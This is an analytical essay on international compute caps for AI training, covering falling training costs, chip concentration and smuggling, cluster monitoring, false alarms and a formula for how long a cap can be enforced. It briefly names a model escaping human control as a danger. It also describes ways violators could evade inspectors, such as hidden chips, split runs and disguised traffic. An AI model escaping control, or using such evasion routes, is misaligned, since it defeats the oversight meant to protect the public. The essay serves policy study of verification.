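According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and comments from Anthropic suggest that training it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that rate, roughly $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, a training run at the cap of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million.

If hardware price-performance grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and algorithms improve by a factor a, the time until the run fits a given budget is

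years = log($100 million / budget) / log(1.3 × a)

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until $10 million | Years until $1 million | Years until $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 17.6 | 26.3 |
| 1.5× | 3.4 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| 3× | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 6× | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 20× | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 60× | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The rows from 1.5 to 6 cover the plausible range for a cap aimed at abilities that no model has yet shown. The rows for 20 and 60 come from Scher's estimates of catching up with existing models, so they apply only if the ceiling is below what existing models can do.

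The exact rate of hardware improvement makes little difference once algorithms are improving too. At the recent rate of 49% a year in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the price would reach $1 million after 3.1 years, instead of the 3.4 years in the row for 3. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, which matches that row.

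These costs are for a developer that already owns its chips. One that has to buy them needs much more cash. To finish today's ceiling run in a month, it would need about 100,000 H100s, which cost $2.6 billion. Finishing in a year would take about 8,000 chips and $210 million. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, a buyer could therefore afford the one-month run about 2.4 years later than the dates in the table, and the one-year run only about six months later.

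### Who has the money

Large AI companies and the states with the biggest AI programmes can already afford the ceiling run at $100 million. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and that Saudi Arabia plans to spend over $100 billion. The European Union wants to help build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. If those processors were only as fast as H100s, one gigafactory could complete the run in a month. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could do it in about two days.

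Smaller states have less money, but they may buy suitable hardware for other reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states without an AI industry run existing models on computers under their own control, at a cost of very roughly tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. For $50 million, such a state could buy about 1,900 H100s. Today's ceiling run would occupy all of them for more than four years, but only five months once better algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of 10. That cut would take 2.1 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, or 1.3 years at a factor of 6. The state would already have paid for the chips, but it would need to connect them with a fast network.

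Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such states can't keep pace with the leaders, though they also point out that a determined state can always build last year's model. A cap would weaken their argument because the level those states have to reach would stay fixed.

Budgets for universities and mid-sized firms are less well documented, so it is easier to start with what a given sum would buy. With $10 million, a university could buy about 380 H100s and complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in eleven weeks. With $1 million, it could buy 38, and the same run would take about two years. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so $1 million is roughly the yearly pay of three. A mid-sized firm that can pay for a small research team can therefore probably pay for a $1 million run too. Only firms and universities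 that treat AI as a major investment would be likely to spend $10 million.

Almost all of these organisations could afford to pass the cap. According to Kumar and Manning, developers had released at least 19 models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2023. A cap at that level would therefore depend on the law and on control of chips from its first day.

### What else a developer needs

The final training run is usually a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that follow the American leaders, use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, even though they can copy some of what the leaders have learned. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final run, the dates in the affordability table move back by 1.7 years if training costs fall by a factor of 3 a year, and by 1.1 years if they fall by a factor of 6.

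Salaries also make up a larger share of the total cost as runs get cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. Ten junior researchers at OpenAI's rates would cost $3.5 million a year, several times the price of a $1 million run. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so ten of them could still cost as much as the run.

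Even a well-funded actor can't always hire the right people. The leading companies pay the most and often hire researchers away from smaller rivals, and much of what they know about large training runs is not public. Still, this barrier may be weakening. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, which suggests more of them now stay elsewhere. AI models that help with research could also replace some of the missing staff.

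A would-be trainer may also struggle to get chips, even though the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the share is probably still below half with Google's and Meta's AI laboratories included. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many smaller developers therefore have to rent from one of a few companies, which could refuse or report them.

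Electricity is a serious obstacle only for large runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and companies take about two years to build the largest data centres. At the same power per chip, 1,000 chips would need less than 2 megawatts.

Data and training after pretraining are harder to price. A developer can download public text for pretraining, but reinforcement learning requires tasks for the model to practise on, software to check the results and people who know how to run the training. Epoch AI thinks developers with little compute will still need to build much of this themselves, even if they can train on a stronger model's outputs.

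The affordability table may overstate how much small trainers gain from new algorithms. Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many methods save a smaller share of compute in small runs. As the ceiling run shrinks, these methods would help less, so the run's price would fall more slowly.

Having already trained a model of the same size is the clearest sign that a developer has the chips and engineering skill for a run. The next table lists existing models and the time until the ceiling run falls to the size of each.

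| Size of the ceiling run | Models known to be at least that large | Years at 1.5× | Years at 3× | Years at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 (mid-2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, from 12 developers (mid-2025) | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 (May 2025) | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

If the size of the required run falls by a factor of 3 a year, at least a dozen developers would have enough experience to carry it out after about two years. The number of developers behind the 324 smaller models is unknown but probably much larger. These developers would still have to learn the best methods, and a strict cap might have taken away the chips they once used. The table therefore shows how common the engineering skill is, but not how many developers could start the run immediately.

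### How far followers lag

Followers can copy a breakthrough within months once they know it is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a tenth of its very rough estimate for OpenAI's o1.

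Keeping up with the leaders overall is harder than copying one breakthrough. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that followers can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage. The leaders can also copy the followers' ideas when those are cheap to adopt. Downloadable models have stayed roughly the same amount of time behind the best ones, but the head of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

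Distillation does the most to help followers. Training on a stronger model's outputs can probably reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad set of abilities, and by more for narrow ones. Developers have distilled R1's reasoning with about 4 billion tokens, which for a 32-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10^24 cap. But the student model still needs its own pretraining, and small students learn less. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%.

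The lag may be larger for the dangerous abilities that a cap is meant to prevent. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it was the best downloadable model at exploiting software flaws, but it gained full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results measure ability rather than what ordinary users could get the models to do.

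### How a cap takes away the leaders' advantage

Without a cap, followers rarely catch the leaders, even though any given model gets cheaper to train. Pilz and colleagues explain that the improvements that lower this cost also let a large investor train a better model. Leaders also increase their spending and keep some of their best methods secret, so they tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

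The size of this effect follows from the earlier rates. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a run, a follower can spend $1 million, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after 3.4 years. But the cost of frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. If the leader keeps up that pace and the follower's budget stays the same, the lag grows by

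log(3.5) / log(3.9) = 0.92

years every year. The follower keeps improving but falls almost a year further behind each year.

After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, many commentators expected more efficient training to reduce spending on chips. Epoch AI argued that it would usually increase spending, because better algorithms make large runs more worthwhile, and that spending would fall only once extra ability had little economic value. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar limit, which they call a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader can hardly improve on them and others can catch up.

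A compute cap legally limits the size of training runs, even when a better model would be very valuable. A leader that obeys a cap of 10^24 FLOP can't use its extra money for a larger run, and anyone with about $1 million can match the largest run allowed. The leader can still pay for more experiments, better data and more chips to run its models. Its remaining advantage depends on what it knows and how widely it can use its models.

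This also weakens a defence against misuse. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading companies could use their stronger models to protect others, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. They also want the leaders to warn governments about new dangers while few others can reproduce them. Under a cap, the first developer to reach a dangerous ability might be breaking the law in secret. It would have no reason to warn anyone, and its model might be stronger than any the defenders could legally train.

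If people may keep using existing models, as Scher and colleagues propose, defenders would at first have models trained with up to about 500 times the compute that a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows. That advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. It would help most against someone who had just passed the cap, and much less against someone who had completed the ceiling run.

### Whether small budgets would catch up anyway

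In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that followers will come close to the leaders even without a cap, because each further increase in compute reduces the loss by less. They assume that the loss depends on compute (C) as follows:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. In the main example, a leader and a follower each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Both benefit equally from improvements in chips, by a factor of 1.4 a year, and in algorithms, by a factor of 2.8 a year. The follower's budget stays at $1,000, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. C includes the effect of better algorithms, so it grows faster than the actual number of operations.

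| Years from the start | Leader's yearly budget | Follower's yearly budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap is largest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the leader's budget keeps growing. By then the leader has made most of the possible reduction in loss, and the follower is still making it.

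A cap would speed up this convergence. If it froze the number of operations in the leader's runs when the gap was largest, the gap after ten years would be about 0.03 instead of 0.09. Cheaper chips would still allow the follower, but not the leader, to train with more operations, and the follower would catch up about 12.6 years after the cap began.

It is less certain what convergence in loss means for ability. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% reliability, which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, a loss gap of 0.09 takes only about 30 tokens to detect, so the models would still differ noticeably after ten years. Their model also predicts that the leader keeps its advantage for longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row, because small differences add up.

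The shape of the loss curve is also uncertain. With an exponent of 0.057, taken from an older study, the gap takes about ten years to peak instead of 3.3. The assumption that everyone has equal access to better algorithms is doubtful too, since leaders keep many of their methods secret.

Gundlach and colleagues' strongest reservation is that their argument may not apply to reinforcement learning and AI-written training data. The argument works for models that imitate a fixed body of human text, because there is only so much to learn from it, but these other methods can teach models things that are not in that text. This is a serious problem for a forecast of dangerous abilities, because about half of the recent progress in downloadable models came from outside pretraining.

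The evidence is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best have come much closer to the best models at any price. People can therefore afford to run models closer to the best available, but running a model doesn't require training one. For training, Gundlach and colleagues had to use parameter count as a rough proxy for compute, and by that measure the gap between small and large models seemed to be constant or growing.

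For a cap, when a follower reaches the capability ceiling matters more than how close it is to the leader. That date depends on the falling price of a training run that reaches the ceiling, so a follower can get there without catching up to the leader. Even if Gundlach and colleagues are wrong and the leaders stay far ahead, a follower with $1 million will eventually be able to afford the run. Their argument is more relevant to whether defenders would still have much better models when that happens.

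## How monitoring grows as more actors can pass the cap

As more actors can afford a forbidden run, inspectors have more owners to watch and smaller clusters to look for. If better algorithms cut the compute a run needs by a factor of 3 a year, a run that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,100 in 2024. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors would have to cut the size of the smallest cluster they monitor by a factor of 3 every year to give the same assurance.

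As more actors become able to exceed the cap, inspectors must register more clusters, check more training runs and follow up more false alarms. More governments have to give them access, and eventually the rules may apply to people who own only an ordinary computer.

### Clusters, runs and false alarms

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates their size and power use from satellite images and building permits in *AI data centers*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis. The images did not always match what the companies had announced, so they give inspectors an independent check on what owners report.

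Overhead images become less useful as the cluster needed to reach the cap shrinks. A cluster of 1,000 chips uses so little power that its building may look like any other from above. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres. They expect anyone who breaks a ban to work covertly, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. Spreading training over separate sites would further weaken monitoring based on cluster size.

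Inspectors also have to check what the registered chips are doing. In a method Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre records all the work its chips do, and inspectors verify the records, for instance by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run.

The smaller the forbidden run, the more complete these records must be. A run of 10^26 FLOP would keep 100,000 H100s busy for a month, so inspectors could rule one out at a site of that size in a given month by accounting for only a small part of the site's work. After four years of progress at a factor of 3 a year, a run with the same result would take 1.2% of the month, and inspectors would have to account for almost 99% of the work. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for about that much from the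 start. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour.

Smaller runs are also easier to confuse with legal work, and inspectors would have more of them to sort through. Suppose inspectors wrongly flag 1% of legal runs and catch 90% of illegal ones. With one illegal run a year, they would have to follow up about 11 alarms if they checked 1,000 runs, and about 1,000 alarms if they checked 100,000. They could flag fewer runs, but would then miss more illegal ones. Between rival governments, each alarm might also lead to a demand to enter a sensitive site.

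Better access would reduce the number of false alarms. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would have difficulty telling what chips are doing from outside signs such as power use, at least when a state is trying to deceive them. Seeing some of the code would make this easier, but owners would then have to reveal more about their work.

### Governments and ordinary users

If a training run at the cap is large, an agreement between the United States and China would cover more than 80% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

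More governments can exceed a compute cap when doing so takes fewer chips. A small state with 1,900 H100s for running existing models could use them to pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. Inspectors would therefore need access to many countries with little or no AI industry. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, so that fewer governments have to take part.

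Even a government that wants to comply may be unable to prove that it is complying. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where all the chips smuggled into China are. If it said so, the United States would probably suspect a secret project. Military data centres raise a similar problem, because a state may refuse to let inspectors in even when it has nothing to hide.

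Ordinary users would notice little of the monitoring at first. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. Chip factories, data centres and buyers of AI chips would have to register, but owners of laptops and phones would not. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, defends it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He guesses that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent, and compares them to the controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which hardly affect the price but cause doctors and patients a lot of trouble.

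Plan A exempts consumer devices because training one frontier model would take about 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, and nobody could organise that in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, the plan would limit production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s, but that date doesn't account for better algorithms. If training a dangerous model takes less compute each year, consumer devices become a concern sooner, even if production doesn't grow.

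### A cap at 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues' proposal shows how much work a strict cap would create. Before starting any training run between 10^22 FLOP and the cap of 10^24 FLOP, developers must report it and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then check that the run uses only methods on an approved list and approve it in writing at the site. At about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, the smallest of these runs costs around $10,000, so the inspection could easily cost more than the training.

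Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. They would list the chips by type, location and, where possible, serial number, and update the list at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Models trained before the agreement need a separate rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but they would ban further training of them above 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would therefore also have to watch for further training of existing models, which takes less compute than training a new one at the cap.

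The Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in a post why these numbers are so far below today's largest runs. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Even if loss were a good guide to ability, scaling laws couldn't predict the amount, because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

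The institute also thinks current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and models have begun to speed up AI research. The numbers also allow for one to two years of algorithmic progress before the agreement starts.

Even so, the institute calls the numbers a gamble. It assumes that 10^24 FLOP, the higher threshold, is too little to build a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement starts. It also assumes that 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold, will remain too little even if someone illegally develops better methods. Inspectors would check the methods in any run between the two thresholds, but not in smaller runs.

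These are good reasons for a low cap for anyone who shares the institute's view of the danger, but a low cap makes monitoring much harder. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. The institute acknowledges this but chose to give it little weight.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to make a forbidden run on unregistered chips impractically slow. The institute calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP:

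16 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds × 730 days ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The two-year estimate assumes 100% utilisation, with every chip running at its full rated speed without a break. At a more realistic 40%, the run would take five years. But the same 16 chips would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week at full speed, or 18 days at 40%. The limit therefore gives some protection against runs above the cap, but hardly any against unreported runs below it.

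The institute admits that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. The minimum time a secret run would take therefore depends on the largest cluster inspectors would miss, rather than on the legal limit. If they missed clusters of up to 160 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation could be finished in six months, compared with five years on 16.

More owners would also have to register each year, even if the limit never changed. If hardware price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the price of computing power equal to 16 H100s will fall from about $500,000 to $93,000 in five years, a price many more small firms and university departments can afford.

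Lowering the limit would add still more owners to monitor. If governments divided it by 3 every year to keep pace with better algorithms, it would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. One commenter on the institute's post argued that if a superintelligence took only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, no agreement could realistically prevent it, so a plan should not depend on enforcing such a limit.

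### How much concentration helps

For now, inspectors' work would be easier because AI chips are concentrated. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and Kokotajlo says about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. The biggest data centres are also becoming harder to hide. If past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

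Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* in Astral Codex Ten. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and governments could trace many of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

That figure may be too optimistic. The median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. These make up about a third of China's computing power, and China has about a tenth of the world's, which implies a world total of roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Finding 98.5% of that total would leave 300,000 unaccounted for. Even if no other chips were hidden, governments would have to find more than half of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that smuggled chips may not appear in the financial and supply records that investigators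 would use to trace them.

Barnett and Scher and colleagues also argue that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. As the ceiling run shrinks, the same number of untracked chips is enough for more runs. The next table assumes that the run needs 10^26 FLOP today and that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed to finish the ceiling run in a month | Runs that 300,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do at once |
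|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 27 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 243 |

The last column is an upper limit because the hidden chips would have many owners, some with too few for a run. But more owners would have enough as a run required fewer chips. A smuggling ring or small cloud company with 1,200 hidden chips could not carry out a ceiling run today, but could after four years.

Plan A can tolerate hidden chips better than a fixed cap can. Its declared projects keep advancing, so a secret project has to overtake them to gain an advantage. Kokotajlo thinks the leftover chips would be too few to do this within a couple of years, though not over decades. If a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, he argues, the declared projects could do it in months. Under a cap, the declared projects have to stop below the ceiling, so a secret project can gain an advantage by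 completing a single training run at the ceiling.

### What verification would cost

Plan A expects verification to cost little compared with the data centres themselves: less than $10 billion for the initial hardware, and perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. The technology isn't finished, but Alexander reports that it could be ready in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

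These estimates depend on most chips being in large data centres. The leading supercomputer of 2030 might contain $200 billion of hardware. One percent of that is $2 billion, enough to pay for permanent inspectors and specially built equipment. For a cluster at the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, 1% is $5,000, which might not cover one visit by an international team. As smaller clusters become dangerous, monitoring would cost more relative to the value of the chips.

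The work of monitoring also depends on the number of sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, monitors over 700 declared facilities. If 1% of the world's AI computing power were in clusters of 100 H100-equivalents each, there would be about 2,000 clusters to monitor in addition to the large data centres. An agency could conceivably monitor that many sites, but its inspectors would have to visit more often than the IAEA's do, because computing clusters are easier to move and reconfigure than nuclear plants.

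### More actors and more chances of a breach

Good monitoring of each actor may not be enough when there are many of them. Suppose that each able actor has a 1% chance each year of breaking the cap without anyone noticing, and that their decisions are independent. With n able actors, the chance of at least one unnoticed breach in a year is

1 − 0.99^n

| Able actors | Chance of at least one unnoticed breach in a year | Chance per actor that would keep the total at 5% |
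|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01% |

If the number of actors able to exceed the cap grew tenfold, governments would have to cut each actor's chance of success to a tenth to keep the overall risk constant. The risk also builds up over time. With five such actors, the chance of at least one breach over ten years is 39%, the same as with 50 actors in one year.

A small breach matters little while the ceiling run is much larger than the cap, but it becomes more worrying as the two get closer in size.

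The 1% annual chance that an actor breaks the cap unnoticed combines the chance that it tries with the chance that inspectors miss it. It would result, for example, if 5% of the actors able to break the cap tried each year and inspectors missed a fifth of them. Governments can therefore reduce the risk by deterring attempts as well as by detecting more of them.

Many of the actors who later become able to exceed the cap may have little interest in doing so. A university would risk its funding and its researchers' careers for a model it could never show anyone, while a government might see a military advantage. Suppose that, each year, five of 500 able actors each have a 1% chance of an unnoticed breach and the other 495 each have a 0.01% chance. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is then about 10%, compared with 99% if all 500 had a 1% chance. That is still about twice the risk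 from the first five alone. Willingness could also rise over time, because a secret model would be more valuable if the cap kept everyone else's models weak.

The actors' chances of breaking the cap are also unlikely to be independent. Many sites might use the same monitoring equipment, for example, and a single flaw in it could let all their owners break the cap. If such a flaw were the only way to break the cap and had a 1% chance of appearing each year, the total risk would be 1% a year whether there were five actors or 500. A shared cause makes a breach in any one year less likely than the table suggests, but a breach would involve more actors at once.

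Actors may also react to each other. If one state suspects that a rival has a secret project, it may start its own, even if the suspicion is wrong. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, which would give their rivals a reason to do the same. But catching one violator and punishing it severely could discourage others.

Having more actors increases the risk even if they all mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each decides by its own estimate of whether the step would do good. Some will overestimate the benefits, and everyone is affected if even one of them acts. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one overestimates the benefits enough to act.

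Suppose that a forbidden model would do harm, and that each actor's estimate of the model's value contains a random error. If the harm is twice the typical size of the error (its standard deviation), each actor has a 2.3% chance of wrongly concluding that the model would be beneficial. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is 11% with five actors, 68% with 50, and nearly 100% with 500. If the actors rely on the same research, their errors will be similar, and the chance that at least one is wrong will be lower. Penalties would also stop some actors who believe that the model would do good.

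Ordinarily, actors can reduce the curse by comparing their estimates before anyone acts, since someone who finds that 49 others disagree has a good reason to reconsider. A developer planning a secret run can't ask for other opinions without revealing the run, so nobody outside the project can correct its mistake.

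## How long a cap can be enforced

If a ceiling run needs 10^26 FLOP today, governments could probably prevent violators from carrying one out for between a few months and nine years. The length depends mostly on how many chips a violator can hide and how fast algorithms improve under the cap. If hidden computing power stopped growing and algorithms improved only slowly, a cap could last for decades, although the agreement behind it might not last that long.

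### Four premises

The argument that every compute cap eventually fails has four premises:

1. The ceiling run gets cheaper every year.
2. As it gets cheaper, more actors become able to carry it out.
3. Inspectors can't reliably find computing clusters below a certain size.
4. One run that nobody notices is enough to defeat the cap's purpose.

Trends in chips and algorithms support the claim that training costs are falling, and it follows that more actors will be able to exceed a compute cap. The claims about the limits of monitoring and the danger of a single breach are more open to dispute.

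One objection is that the ceiling run can't shrink forever. A model has to absorb a certain amount of information, and no algorithm can extract it with almost no computation. If the ceiling run could never fall below 10^25 FLOP, for example, a violator with 100 H100s would always need about eight years to finish it, and inspectors who could find every larger cluster might enforce the cap indefinitely. But nobody has shown that there is a minimum anywhere near that high.

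Many people who want an agreement accept that it would be temporary. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the United States and China should plan to get what they want from a deal within a decade or two, partly because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

### Where monitoring stops

Inspectors can find small clusters if governments allow sufficiently intrusive measures, such as licensing every graphics card and searching university basements. The detection floor is therefore partly a political choice about how much money to spend on searching and how much freedom to restrict.

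Alexander expects that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other will become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Some cheap measures could delay that point. Alexander thinks preventing it entirely might take authoritarian-seeming measures or a general slowdown of economic progress.

A violator might also split a run between several clusters, each small enough to be legal. This is still difficult, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data and ordinary connections are slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, or 5 × 10^23 FLOP if the frontier is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26. But if algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year, the compute needed to match a run at the 10^26 FLOP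 ceiling would fall to that level in less than five years.

Barnett suggests that governments could respond to decentralised training by limiting the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, lowering the number of chips it may contain, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. However, skilled violators might disguise their traffic, and a lower chip limit would bring back the problem of monitoring many small owners.

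Inspectors can also watch the few researchers who can currently advance the frontier of AI, and other governments might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project. This would help most in the early years, because later a violator might need only competent engineers and a published recipe.

The premise about monitoring holds as long as governments refuse to search ordinary computers, but that limit could change. Strict control of new chips could also keep the amount of hidden hardware small, even if inspectors never found all of it.

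### Whether one unnoticed run is enough

A single breach could matter a lot because a model is far easier to run than to train. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but runs on only a few. A model is made up of numbers called weights, and those of the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Catching the violator afterwards might not undo the breach. Training normally leaves copies of the model on many machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A government that deleted all of them could not prove it to a rival, because nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone. If the model could do AI research, it might also find better algorithms without another large training run, which would make the next breach easier.

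The main reply is that a violator with few chips could run only a few copies of its model, so governments might have time to respond. A small secret project would also struggle to turn a clever model into military power, because it would need factories, robots or weapons, and other countries might see it building them.

But the number of copies may not be small. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it. Chips that trained a model for a year could therefore generate about three times as many tokens in the next year as the model was trained on, if they worked equally efficiently.

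Suppose a violator trains a model with 110 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, which takes 160 H100s about a year. If the same chips ran as efficiently as they did in training, they could generate 9 trillion tokens in the following year. A copy running continuously at 10 tokens a second generates about 315 million tokens a year, so that would be enough for about 28,000 copies. Chips are usually much less efficient at generating text than at training. At a tenth of the efficiency, they could still run almost 3,000 copies continuously, though fewer if each copy had to generate a lot of text before reaching an answer.

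Governments could run far more copies of their own models. Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of more than 9,000 such clusters. But if everyone else had obeyed the cap, those models would be weaker, and it is unclear how far the extra copies would make up for that.

The strength of the reply depends on the danger the cap is meant to prevent. If the worry is that a rival will gain a military advantage, a small violator might well need years to exploit its model, and governments could use that time. If the worry is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that escapes human control, a few copies could be enough to cause the harm. The reply also fails if nobody notices the training run, and a project that kept its model for research would show few outward signs.

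One unnoticed training run need not be fatal, but a plan that depends on surviving one needs a way to detect the model once it is in use and a response that works quickly enough.

### A formula for the enforcement lifetime

A simple formula shows how the main quantities combine. Let C be the compute needed for the ceiling run today, and U the compute that an unwatched actor can muster, which means the operations it could perform within a year, say, on chips that inspectors would miss. Their ratio is

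R = C / U

Each year, better algorithms divide the ceiling run by a, and the unwatched actor's compute grows by a factor of s. After T years the run fits when

C / a^T = U × s^T

Rearranging gives (a × s)^T = R, and taking logarithms gives the enforcement lifetime:

T = ln R / (ln a + ln s)

If R is 1,000 and s is 1.3, the lifetime is about 5 years when a is 3 and about 2 years when a is 20. If governments could hold a to 1.2 and stop unwatched compute from growing (s = 1), the lifetime would be about 38 years.

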